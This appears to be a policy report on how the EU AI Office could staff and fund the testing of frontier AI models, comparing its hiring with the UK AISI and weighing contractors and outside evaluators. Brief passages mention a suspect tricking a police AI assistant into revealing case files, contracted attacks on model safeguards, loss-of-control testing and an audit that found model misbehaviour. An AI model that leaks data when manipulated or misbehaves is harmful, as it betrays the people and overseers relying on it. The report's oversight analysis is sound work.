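At that price, 40 contract agents would cost about €4 million a year. Pour Demain recommends 160 people for general-purpose models. The two supervisory units have 72, and adding the other 88 would cost about €9 million a year. Even if the best technical staff cost twice as much, this would be a tiny expense for the EU, so the total budget doesn't seem to be what keeps the AI Office small. The Commission and the member states have to prioritize these posts over others, and then find people willing to take them.

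#### What happens after 2027

The EU's current long-term budget ends in 2027, and so does the Digital Europe programme that pays for most of the Omnibus posts. For 2028 to 2034, the Commission has proposed merging Digital Europe into a much larger European Competitiveness Fund. It could easily pay for a few dozen more supervisors, but supervision would compete with research and support for industry for the money.

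The estimated €8 million a year after 2027 would roughly maintain the 53 posts but wouldn't pay to expand the AI Safety unit further. The European Commission has also said that the 40 jobs, which it expects to fill in 2027, depend on the 2028–2034 budget. That is understandable, because contracts signed in 2027 will mostly run into that period. But it means the Office can't yet be sure of keeping the people it hires next year, let alone plan for 160 by 2030.

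### National authorities

Article 70 of the AI Act also requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify high-risk products. One market surveillance authority must serve as the country's single point of contact.

Article 70 also requires the authorities to have enough money, equipment and staff. The staff must include enough permanently available people who understand AI technologies in depth, as well as data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant law. But the article doesn't specify how many people are enough, so a small country could argue that five are.

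#### How many states are ready

By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was, though the deadline was 2 August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in a Chinese news report (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). More states have probably done so since. A country that hasn't notified the Commission may still have AI supervisors, since it may have chosen an authority but not finished the legislation. A country can also name a contact point without hiring anyone.

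It is much harder to find out how many people these authorities employ. Article 70 requires states to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff, and to assess whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, where the member states discuss them, but the article doesn't require anyone to publish them. Any national headcounts would also be difficult to compare, because many of these authorities also supervise other things. For example, AKOS, which publishes guidance on the AI Act, is also Slovenia's regulator for communications networks, so its total staff would be a poor guide to how many people there can examine an AI system.

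The Commission has acknowledged that states struggle to find specialists for these authorities, and has used this to argue for moving more supervision to Brussels. When it proposed postponing the high-risk rules in November 2025, it partly blamed member states for being slow to implement the Act, Kroet reports. In summer 2026, it said effective enforcement would depend on states naming their authorities and giving them adequate resources, according to a summary by OPI, the Greek copyright organisation.

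#### Why few of them will test a frontier model

Even a well-staffed national authority would have little reason to test a frontier model, because it can't enforce the rules for models and mostly supervises products that other companies build with them. For example, if a German firm sells a recruitment tool that runs on an OpenAI model, the authority could check whether the tool treats women unfairly by giving it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. This requires statistics and some knowledge of recruitment, but not access to the model's weights, a simulated company network or expertise in virology.

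A few harder cases remain because the Omnibus left certain police systems with national authorities, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. If a model's developer sold its own assistant to a police force, a national authority would supervise it. That authority might reasonably want to check whether a suspect could trick the assistant into revealing case files. It would need staff who are good at attacking AI systems, with some of the same skills the AI Office is looking for. But it would be testing one product for one use rather than everything the model can do.

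Spreading frontier testing across the member states would also be inefficient. If every state hired two people who could test frontier models, the EU would have 54 testers, more than the whole AI Safety unit. But two testers per state couldn't cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation, and each of the 27 teams would need a secure test environment and access to the same models. If the same 54 people worked in one place, they could run the tests in the middle case and have 22 people left to build new tests.

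## Why the AI Office finds technical staff hard to hire, and what could change that

Putting all the testers in Brussels helps only if enough testers want to work there. Suppose a Dutch engineer has spent six years testing models for an AI company in London. She is good at elicitation, probably the hardest audit skill to find, and she would like to work for the AI Office.

### One engineer's application

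Applicants for the technology profile in the European Commission's July 2026 call for contract agents must be EU citizens, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory knowledge of a second. Dutch and English meet the language requirement.

The AI Office job is in Function Group IV, the highest of the four levels for contract agents. An applicant has to fill in a form for the AI Office by 8 September and also register in the database of EPSO, the EU's central recruitment office.

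Then she waits for a job to open in 2027. If the AI Office counts her among the "best matches" in its database, she may have to sit multiple-choice tests, attend an interview, or both, and neither obliges the Commission to offer her a job. She would start almost four months after the deadline at the earliest and almost 16 at the latest. She may also never hear back. In a notice for a legal officer on the same type of contract, the European Commission (2026) says it will notify only the candidates it selects for interview.

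If the AI Office chooses a candidate, she has to provide character references and proof of her qualifications, and pass a medical check. Her first contract lasts one year, including nine months of probation. The Commission can renew it, but only up to a total of six years.

### What the job pays

The 2026 call doesn't list a salary. The closest published figure is from December 2024, when the European Commission offered legal and policy officers at the AI Office around €4,100 to €8,600 a month, or €49,000 to €103,000 a year. Transformer reports $55,000 to $120,000 for the AI Office's job postings in 2025, which is nearly the same range. The EU adjusts its salaries every year, so the current figures are probably a little higher.

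EU staff pay no national income tax on these salaries, but they do pay an EU tax, at rates that rise from 8% to 45% across income bands. Most of them pay much less than they would under Belgian income tax, which takes 50% of income above roughly €50,000. The engineer would also get a 16% expatriation allowance, because she isn't Belgian and hasn't been living in Belgium. At the top of the range, this would bring her pay to about €120,000 a year before tax.

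A European software company would have to offer well over €120,000 before tax to leave her equally well off. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. The AI Office can therefore probably compete with many ordinary European technology firms, at least for people it places high on the pay grid. It would struggle to attract an experienced engineer from any of them at €4,100 a month.

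The AI Office can't match the pay at top AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn packages worth seven figures, according to Transformer. One million dollars is about €850,000, seven times the top of the AI Office's range with the allowance included. The real difference is smaller, because company staff pay normal income tax and probably receive much of their package in shares. But the gap is still so large that a 20% or 30% rise in EU salaries would barely narrow it.

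The pay grid is rigid. It sets pay by function group, grade and step, and the Commission places recruits on it according to their experience. A recruit who showed the Commission a better offer from an AI company probably wouldn't get higher pay.

Still, some people have taken the job. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, was the AI Safety unit's first staff member. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AISI. The AI Office also recruited 27 technology specialists through two calls in 2024. So the AI Office can hire good people despite the low pay, but only those willing to earn much less than they could elsewhere. These people can usually choose between several public-interest employers, and the job's other drawbacks matter more to them.

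### Citizenship and national balance

The Dutch engineer is eligible to work at the AI Office, but her British, American and Indian colleagues aren't. This probably excludes a large share of the people with the right experience, because most of the leading AI companies are American and they do much of their European work in London.

The law on hiring non-EU citizens is more flexible than the job advertisements suggest. Kroet recalls in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as chief economist for competition cases in 2023. It defended the choice by pointing out that EU rules allow non-EU staff under certain conditions. But French President Emmanuel Macron and others objected to a non-European in a post with influence over fines on American technology companies, and she withdrew. The AI Office will face the same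 objection to any American it wants to hire, since most of the companies it supervises are American too.

A government may reasonably prefer its own citizens for testing work, because testers see trade secrets and security flaws. But that preference is much harder to justify for someone who runs biology tests than for someone who decides on fines, and the call does not distinguish between them.

The evidence that national balance makes hiring harder is less convincing. According to Transformer, pressure to balance the 27 nationalities has slowed the AI Office's hiring and shrunk the pool of candidates. But András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, told the outlet that he doesn't think balance is a hard requirement, though he suspects an implicit political wish for diverse staff.

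The official rules support him. The Commission encourages applications from 14 countries with too few staff, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, but it reserves no posts for them and promises to choose on merit. If anything, this policy would help the Dutch engineer. Pressure to balance nationalities may be increasing, though. According to Euronews' *Can EU recruitment deliver a Commission that fairly represents all 27 countries?* (2026), 15 of the 27 nationalities have too few people in the Commission's junior administrator posts, and new recruitment rules are meant to correct that. In a team with only three or four testers for each risk, even a mild preference for certain nationalities could lead the AI Office to pass over its best candidate.

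### Slow procedures and short contracts

Slow hiring does more obvious damage. Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group, told Transformer that some potential recruits took other jobs while they waited, though he didn't say how many. His account is easy to believe. Applications for the AI Office's first recruitment round closed on 27 March 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, and the round was still going on more than eight months later.

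Recruiting permanent officials can take even longer. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Civil service* (2024) describes a set of competitions for IT specialists that EPSO published in February 2022 and completed in spring 2024. Someone with the Dutch engineer's experience can find another job in a few weeks, so the people still available after a year or two are often not the ones the AI Office most wanted.

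The six-year limit on the contract is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because many engineers in the AI industry would have moved on by then anyway. The first year is more of a problem, because a recruit would have to move to Brussels for a job that might end after twelve months. That may be fine for a single person of 28, but it is harder for someone with a partner and school-age children, and many of the most experienced people are in that position.

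The six-year limit hurts the AI Office more than the engineer. If it hires her in early 2027 and she doesn't find a permanent post, it has to let her go by early 2033. By then she may know more than anyone else about how a particular company's models behave. Some staff leave much earlier. At least two members of the AI Office had moved to AISI by September 2025, according to Transformer.

### Rules for people from AI companies

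Under conflict-of-interest rules, EU staff may not handle a matter in which they have a personal financial interest, and the Dutch engineer probably owns shares in her current employer. She would have to sell them or stay out of every case involving that company, which might be the one she understands best. For two years after leaving the Commission, she would have to report new jobs to it, and it could forbid some of them.

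These rules seem necessary, because a company facing a large fine would check whether the person who tested its model owned shares in a competitor. The rules don't appear to have kept many people out, though anyone put off by them would probably never have applied. Möller's move from Google shows that the AI Office can hire from the companies it supervises.

### The small pool of specialists

Siddhi Pal, who studies the AI workforce at the European think tank interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is "very small". She said many of the best move to the United States for higher pay or settle in European centres such as London, Paris and Amsterdam.

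She gave no figures, and "AI talent" is a much broader group than people who can test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Europe may have only a few hundred such people, though this is a guess. In the middle case of the staffing estimate, the AI Office needs 32 testers, so it would have to persuade a sizeable fraction of this small group to move to Brussels.

The auditors found a similar problem in IT hiring. They estimate that a selection procedure needs about 9 to 12 candidates per post to give the employer a real choice. For some very specialised IT profiles, the EU institutions had only four to six applicants for each place on the list of successful candidates, even though they offered higher grades than usual. Experienced model testers are almost certainly harder to find than IT specialists.

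Brussels itself is a mild disadvantage. It has good international schools and direct trains to London, Paris and Amsterdam, but no frontier AI company has its main research team there. An engineer who moved there would have fewer colleagues to learn from, and a partner who also works in AI would have fewer jobs to choose from. The Commission allows some teleworking, but testers who handle secret models will often have to work in a secure room.

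### Eighteen months without a head of AI safety

The AI Safety unit had no head from June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The Lead Scientific Adviser post took even longer to fill. The Commission advertised it in November 2024 and appointed Alessandro Abate in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began.

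The delay wasn't due to a lack of applicants, since the Commission had received "dozens of applications" for the adviser post by May 2025, according to Kroet. Perhaps few of them were good enough, or the best ones wanted more money. The Commission had also said it would prefer a candidate from a European country, which must have narrowed the field. Whatever the reason, the Commission took 21 months to choose one person from dozens of applicants, so its hiring procedure is a problem as well as its pay.

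The vacancies probably made other jobs harder to fill. In 2024, Petropoulos and Reddel predicted in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the AI Office would struggle to attract technical staff without a well-qualified scientific leader. Good researchers tend to ask who they would work for. Petropoulos and Reddel also feared that the Commission would pick someone from its own staff, which was unlikely to include a highly qualified AI scientist.

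Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, is a professor at Oxford. He works on verifying and controlling systems that behave partly at random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. This is serious technical work, closely related to drawing out a chatbot's hidden abilities, though not the same. Delescluse has two decades of experience in digital policy, which is useful for running a unit inside the Commission but less likely to attract machine-learning researchers. Both posts are now filled, so this obstacle to hiring is mostly gone.

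### How the UK hired faster

AISI started in 2023 and had about 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. A year later, the AI Safety unit had about 40 people, not all of them technical. Both compete for the same specialists and neither can match the AI companies' pay, so comparing them gives the best available evidence of which obstacles to hiring matter.

| | AI Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|
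| Nationality | EU citizens, with rare exceptions | Nearly any, for many technical roles |
| Pay | Fixed EU grid, low tax | Above normal civil service rates, UK tax |
| Hiring process | The Commission's | Free of much of the usual bureaucracy |
| Location | Brussels | London |
| Legal powers over companies | Can demand access and fine | None |

The UK government deliberately kept AISI out of much of its normal bureaucracy. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that this let it act like one of the "great startups within government". Petropoulos and Reddel report that AISI also used experience at frontier AI companies as a key measure of its hiring success, and that in less than three months it recruited people with a combined total of more than 50 years of such experience. Its senior recruits include Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

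AISI can pay more than the UK civil service usually does, and the UK government is also willing to pay well for AI jobs in other departments. *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (Dunton, 2026) describes a senior post that pays up to about €185,000 at the 2025 exchange rate, far above the AI Office's range for specialists. That job is outside AISI and involves managing the use of AI, so it is weak evidence of what a tester at AISI earns. UK income tax would also remove much of the difference in pay.

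Pay therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for AISI's lead. AISI still pays far less than the companies it recruits from, and its staff accept that. Its biggest advantages are probably that it can hire almost anyone, can do so quickly, and is in London, where many of the candidates already live. It also had a larger budget from the start. The EU could copy most of these advantages other than the location.

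The comparison is unfair to the AI Office in one way. AISI has no law to enforce, so its staff can choose interesting research questions and rarely have to defend a result against a company's lawyers. Uuk similarly told Transformer that AISI's staff aren't part of a regulatory environment. AISI also depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, so close personal ties to those companies are useful, whereas the same ties can cause a regulator that issues fines to lose a case.

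But the law also gives the AI Office powers that could attract engineers. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for its cyber team, describes the institute as the "world's largest and best-funded team" of its kind, with direct lines to the prime minister's office. The AI Office can tell the Dutch engineer that it has the right to demand a model's weights and make the company fix the problems she finds. *Why work at the EU AI Office?*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that people who join a new and growing organisation have a good chance of reaching a leading role. Arguments like these could well persuade someone who is already prepared to take a large pay cut.

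### What the Commission could do under current law

EU staff law is more flexible than its reputation suggests. The auditors concluded that the institutions weren't making full use of that flexibility, and the European Commission (2024) agreed and accepted all their recommendations. The cost figures here are rough estimates, some based on the average staff costs in the budget for the Digital Omnibus.

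| Change | Current law allows it? | Rough extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary agents at higher grades | Yes | €87,000 a year per person |
| Faster selection | Yes | A few recruiters' salaries |
| Exceptions to the citizenship rule | Yes, case by case | Almost nothing |
| Special advisers | Yes | Fees for a few people |
| Seconded national experts | Yes | Allowances, while the home country pays the salary |
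| Special pay for technical staff | No | €1.5 million a year for 30 people at €50,000 each |
| Separate agency with its own pay scale | No | About €16 million a year for 160 people |

#### Temporary agents

Hiring testers as temporary agents looks like the best of these options. The Commission uses temporary agents to fill a post for a limited time or for "highly specialised tasks", a phrase from a vacancy notice in the AI Office's own department (European Commission, 2025). Testing frontier models is clearly such a task. The staff rules don't limit the grade at which the Commission can recruit temporary agents, so it can take market pay into account. It can also organise a selection whenever it needs one.

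The Commission has already used temporary agents to help staff its new health emergency and defence industry departments quickly. In 2023, temporary agents held 20% of the occupied permanent posts in its competition department, whose work is closer to the AI Office's. Across the Commission, the number of temporary agents in permanent posts rose from 787 in 2019 to 2,299 in 2023.

A contract agent costs about €101,000 a year. If a temporary agent costs as much as an official, about €188,000, moving 30 testers from contract to temporary posts would cost an extra €2.6 million a year. The posts would be a bigger problem than the money, because temporary agents count towards the fixed number of posts that the EU budget allows the Commission, while contract agents don't. The Commission has promised to keep its staffing stable until the end of 2027, so another department would have to give up a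 post for every tester moved.

Temporary contracts also last six years at most, so the AI Office would still lose experienced testers. It could keep some of them through the internal competitions that the Commission already holds regularly, which let temporary agents become permanent officials. USF, a federation of staff unions, fears that temporary contracts will become the normal way into the EU civil service, and its *Position Paper on the Large-Scale Review* (2026) calls for strict limits on them. That worry is fair for the Commission in general, but less so for a few dozen specialists who might never apply for a permanent post.

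#### Faster selection and more nationalities

The cheapest improvement would be to test and interview people before a job opens. The AI Office could have invited its strongest applicants to tests and interviews in autumn 2026, so that it could make offers as soon as it had the 2027 budget. Some interviews would not lead to an offer, but that would do far less harm than losing the best applicants. The office could also tell applicants within a month whether they have a realistic chance.

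Exceptions to the citizenship rule would cost almost nothing, but they would take political courage. The Commission could begin with a British or Canadian specialist in biological risks who has no say in fines. Five or ten such specialists might fill the AI Office's most difficult posts without changing the office's character. After the Scott Morton affair, the Commission will probably want to have a public explanation ready for each hire.

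#### Special advisers and national experts

The Commission can engage outside experts as special advisers without a competition, often part-time, and can do so very quickly. Agence Europe's *Catherine Day to chair think tank on future of civil service* (2025) reports that the Commission appointed Day, its former secretary-general, as a special adviser "with immediate effect". A leading researcher could help the AI Office as a special adviser, for instance by checking whether a team has tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. But special advisers can keep their other jobs, so conflicts of interest are likely, and a few days a month isn't enough time to run a test.

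Seconded national experts work for the Commission for a few years while their own government usually continues to pay them. They make up 11% of the staff in the Commission's financial services department. The same share of the AI Safety unit would be four or five people. Secondment suits the risks for which governments already have experts. A national cyber agency or defence laboratory might lend someone who knows how attackers break into networks or how amateurs fail at making nerve agents, and who already has a security clearance. Few governments employ anyone who has spent years working with frontier models, so secondment won't bring in many people like the Dutch engineer.

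### What would need new legislation

The Staff Regulations, the law that governs employment in the EU institutions, set the pay grid and the allowances. A special allowance for technical staff would therefore almost certainly need an amendment, which the Commission would have to propose and the European Parliament and the Council to adopt. An allowance of €50,000 would bring the AI Office's best-paid specialists to about €170,000 before tax. Few people would give up a million-dollar package for that, but it could easily be enough to make someone choose Brussels over another public employer.

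Matching AI companies' pay packages of €850,000 for 30 testers would cost about €25 million a year. The EU could afford that, and the sum is tiny next to the fines the AI Office can impose, but no government is likely to vote to pay testers far more than the Commission's president.

A separate agency would be the most ambitious reform. Most EU agencies have their own recruitment policies but use the same pay grid as the Commission, so a new agency wouldn't solve the pay problem by itself. The European Central Bank, which supervises large banks, sets its own salaries. If an AI agency could do the same and spent €200,000 a year on each of 160 people, its staff would cost €32 million a year, about twice as much as the same number of contract agents. It would also have its own administrative costs. Legislators would have to amend the AI Act, because it makes the AI Office part of the Commission.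 EU case law also limits how much discretion legislators can give an agency, so the Commission might have to keep the decisions on fines.

These changes would take years. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. While the changes were under way, the AI Office's best people might leave rather than wait to learn what happens to their jobs.

The political mood is also against new agencies. In October 2026, a group of nine outside experts led by Day published a report on the future of the Commission's civil service. According to Europa Press' *Reducir agencias, abrir a externos altos cargos y más IA* (2026), the group wants fewer agencies and wants to open senior posts to outsiders. The second change would have helped in the long search for a head of AI safety.

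Much of the rest has little to do with hiring model testers. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026) describes proposals for a Chief AI Officer and an AI officer in every department, who would help the Commission use AI in its own work. If the Commission adopts them, the AI Office may have to compete with other departments for the few technical staff the Commission already has. The advisers also criticise a culture that punishes failed experiments more than inaction, which may partly explain why the Commission is so reluctant to use the exceptions it already has.

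The group kept to the existing Staff Regulations and recommended making better use of the current mix of permanent and temporary staff, as Encompass' *Reforming the European Commission’s civil service as a case of institutional adaptation* explains. The group's advice doesn't bind the Commission. The European Commission says Piotr Serafin, the commissioner responsible for staff, will present the final proposals by the end of 2026.

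Serafin is unlikely to propose new pay rules. The staff union Renouveau & Démocratie (2025) wrote in November that a Commission representative had orally assured staff that there would be no further reform of the Staff Regulations, and asked for a written guarantee. The unions have reason to worry about another reform, because the last two, in 2004 and 2014, both saved money on salaries and pensions. If the Commission reopened the regulations to pay a few dozen AI specialists more, member states could use the opportunity to cut pay for other staff.

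## Using outside evaluators, national institutes and automated tests

New pay rules would take years, but the AI Office doesn't have to employ everyone who tests a model for it. It has five other sources of help:

| Source | Rough capacity | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | 4 to 7 full-time people | AI Office | Members have other jobs |
| Contractors | About 15 full-time people | AI Office, about €3 million a year | Much of the expertise leaves when the contracts end |
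| Other public bodies | Varies from year to year | Their own governments | They set their own priorities |
| Evaluators hired by providers | Grows with the number of releases | The provider | The company picks its own examiner |
| AI agents | Limited mainly by computing power | AI Office | They can't do every part of an audit |

The first two capacities are estimates. Adding up the rows would overstate the total, because some people and organisations appear in several rows.

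### The Scientific Panel

The European Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two years (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as model evaluation, cyber offence or verifying how much computation a company has used (European Commission, *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel*, 2025).

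At least four-fifths of the panel's members must also come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with one to three from each country if suitable people apply. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, blamed member states for these quotas and doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert in such a young field. Zenner, who works for Axel Voss in the European Parliament, wanted more people with direct experience of testing frontier models.

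The result looks better than he feared. The European Commission's list of members includes people from all 27 member states, but also Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the testing organisation Apollo Research. Eleven members come from outside the four-fifths group, one fewer than the maximum. The panel therefore gives the AI Office access to American, British and Canadian experts it could rarely hire as staff.

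The main problem is time, because most members are academics with full-time jobs. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires "necessary effort" from them but doesn't specify a number of days. If each member gave one day a month, the panel would provide 720 days a year, or the equivalent of 3.6 full-time people. Two days a month would be equivalent to 7.2. This time would have to cover all of the panel's work, including advising on which models carry systemic risk and supporting national authorities, which can ask for its help.

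Members get paid only when the Commission appoints them to a task that the AI Office has requested. Each task normally has one rapporteur and two contributors. For other work, such as preparing an alert about a dangerous model, members can claim travel expenses at most. They may not delegate their responsibilities, so a professor can't hand a task to her research group, as academics often do.

A rapporteur needs the approval of a third of the panel, or 20 people, just to ask the Commission to request information from a company. If the AI Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors may see the answer.

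So far, the panel has mainly given advice. It contributed questions, probably useful ones, to the requests the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel first met in person on 23 November and was then still discussing the scope of its initial work on evaluations and the main risks. That is slow for a body whose members serve only 24 months.

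If the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model, it must check whether this affects the member's independence in any panel task already under way and, if so, reassign that task.

#### Conflicts of interest

Panel members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their current investments and any jobs, consultancy and research funding from the past five years, and the Commission publishes these declarations. Past ties don't exclude anyone, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Zenner argues that such links are acceptable as long as enough members have none, which seems reasonable.

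The rules cover ties with the AI Office and its contractors less thoroughly. Adam Gleave, a panel member, co-founded FAR.AI, which leads one of the AI Office's testing contracts. The panel's secretariat would have to exclude him from any review of that work. Alessandro Abate was still on the list of members in November, three months after his appointment as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. If he holds both positions, he advises the Office while sitting on the body that is supposed to warn it independently.

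### Contractors

In 2025 the Commission put out a tender for technical help with AI safety, worth €9,080,000 according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the tender notice, divides the work into six lots, five of them for particular risks. Contractors for these five have to:

- model how each risk could lead to harm, and set thresholds;
- build new tests that only the Commission can use;
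- fit existing public tests into the same framework;
- write a standard procedure and a reporting template;
- run complex tests on request, including attacks on a model's safeguards and studies with human participants;
- brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing methods.

The sixth lot is for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents. The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists budgets for four of the lots.

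| Lot | Budget | Contractors that have announced their role |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | – |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | – |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| Sociotechnical risks | €2.28 million together with the software lot | Technopolis Group and partners |
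| Testing software | See above | – |

The weapons contract runs for three years. FAR.AI (2026) describes itself in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* as an independent non-profit. It leads on attacking safeguards, SecureBio leads on biological threats and SaferAI leads on risk modelling, while three subcontractors do other specialist work. The contract gives the AI Office access to weapons expertise that it would find very hard to hire. Technopolis Group began its project in January and will finish at the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

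#### What €9 million buys

The tender comes to about €3 million a year over three years. If a specialist costs €200,000 a year including overheads, that pays for 15 people, or two to three per lot. The same money would pay for about 30 contract agents at the Commission's average cost, but the AI Office would first have to recruit them.

According to Contracts Finder (2024), the British government paid Pattern Labs, the security firm now called Irregular, £459,000 for nine months of designing cyber tests and advising on their use, or about €730,000 a year. If the EU's cyber lot also runs for three years, it has less money per year, about €670,000, to cover a wider range of work, including workshops, briefings and requests as well as tests. If one person costs €200,000 for 40 working weeks, the 88 person-weeks guessed for AISI's Zero Energy network would cost €440,000. The lot's full budget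 would pay for four such networks, with little left over for using them.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what the contractors have delivered, partly because the AI Office sensibly keeps its tests secret. If it published them, companies could train their models on them. But outsiders also cannot check whether secret tests are any good, so the AI Office's own staff have to do that.

#### The same names everywhere

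In April 2025, more than 50 organisations took part in an AI Office meeting on evaluation, according to Irregular's *Pattern Labs cybersecurity talk at AI evaluations session of EU AI office* (2025). That figure probably overstates the number of capable evaluators, since an organisation can take part in such a meeting without being able to test frontier models.

Many capable outside evaluators already have other customers. SecureBio (2026) says it previously had a contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for biological tests. SaferAI reviewed AISI's risk assessment methods for about £64,000, according to Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*.

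Sharing contractors has some benefit, because a contractor can reuse what it learned elsewhere. But three governments that hire the same firm may get three reports that miss the same problems. And when several companies release models in the same month, clients will all want the same few dozen evaluators at once.

### National institutes and the international network

The closest public partner is the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which runs the panel's secretariat with the AI Office. Because it belongs to the Commission, it can work on a case without a tender and handle confidential files fairly easily. It already helps enforce the Digital Services Act through its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. But it recruits under the same staff rules as the AI Office, so it has the same trouble finding people who can do elicitation.

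France set up INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025. INESIA is a network of existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. These bodies have expertise, especially in security and measurement, but setting up INESIA didn't add many staff. France could lend the AI Office a few people for a hacking test. It is less likely to take over a steady share of the Office's work, because these bodies have their own jobs to do.

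AISI is the most capable partner but also the most awkward, because it belongs to a government outside the EU. The AI Office can use AISI's published results as a reason to investigate, but it can't order AISI to test a particular model, and AISI may hold details it has promised to keep secret. A closer partnership could also reduce AISI's access to models, since companies give that access voluntarily and might give less if its findings regularly led to EU fines.

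The AI Office also belongs to an international network of government AI institutes. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to third joint testing exercise* describes the network's exercise on testing AI agents, which followed two earlier exercises in San Francisco and Paris. Members compared testing methods and found that small changes in a test's design can significantly affect the result. Such exercises are good training and help regulators agree on what a proper test looks like, but they don't establish whether a particular company has complied with the AI Act.

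#### The US centre loses its head

*Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (Euronews, November 2026) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had no leader and was moving closer to the White House. Headlines in Euronews' German and Spanish editions added that the centre had stopped publishing reports. Critics feared that the centre might soften its findings on cyberattacks and biological weapons to suit the technology industry.

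The vacancy alone is weak evidence of decline, since the AI Safety unit in Brussels kept working through 18 months without a head. The end of public reports matters more to the EU, because the AI Office can't use results it doesn't see. If political pressure did influence the findings, EU regulators would also have little reason to rely on a reassuring American report about an American model.

The EU couldn't have prevented any of this. A partner can change its priorities after an election or a budget cut, and the AI Office would then lose the capacity that partner provided. A week after the Euronews report, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers recommended that Europe expand its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies and "non-European actors" that develop it. Their statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, also supports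 international cooperation. The two aims are reasonably compatible if the AI Office uses foreign results to decide what to investigate and can repeat the important tests itself.

### Evaluators that companies hire themselves

The Code of Practice provides the cheapest help, because the companies pay for it. Companies that signed its safety chapter must have independent external evaluators test each model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows two exceptions:

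- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that the company has already assessed, or one that was on the market before July 2025;
- the company searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains the first exception with Anthropic's model family. If the company shows that its largest model, Opus, is safe, and protects the smaller Sonnet and Haiku in a similar way, it has little extra to do for those two. Smaller models are normally less capable, but they can still behave worse. In Anthropic's own automated audit, the small Haiku 5.5 had a worse misbehaviour score than the much stronger Fable 5.2. The exception requires that the company knows of no difference in behaviour that would materially increase the risk, so whether it applies depends on how hard the company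 has looked.

The second exception could become a loophole. Qualified evaluators are scarce, and the Code doesn't say how much a company has to offer them. A company that advertises a difficult job for a low fee, starting next month, may truthfully report that nobody suitable applied. It then only has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

#### Access and independence

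The Code mentions access for external evaluators to the model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' queries without permission. But much of this applies only "as appropriate", and the company is the first to decide what is appropriate. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) criticise the Code for leaving this open and report that evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time.

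Evaluators' financial dependence on the companies they test is a harder problem. The Code's list of qualifications covers expertise, information security and protection of trade secrets, but includes no limit on how much of an evaluator's income may come from the company it is testing. An evaluator that earns half its revenue from one AI company has a reason to avoid upsetting it, because the company can hire someone else next time, even if it never asks for a friendlier report.

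Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, since the companies they audit also choose and pay them. EU law tries to limit it by making large listed companies change auditors regularly and restricting what else an auditor can sell them. The AI Office has only begun to work out such rules for AI. In June 2026, the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified external evaluators should be. The workshop was planned for mid-July, about two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

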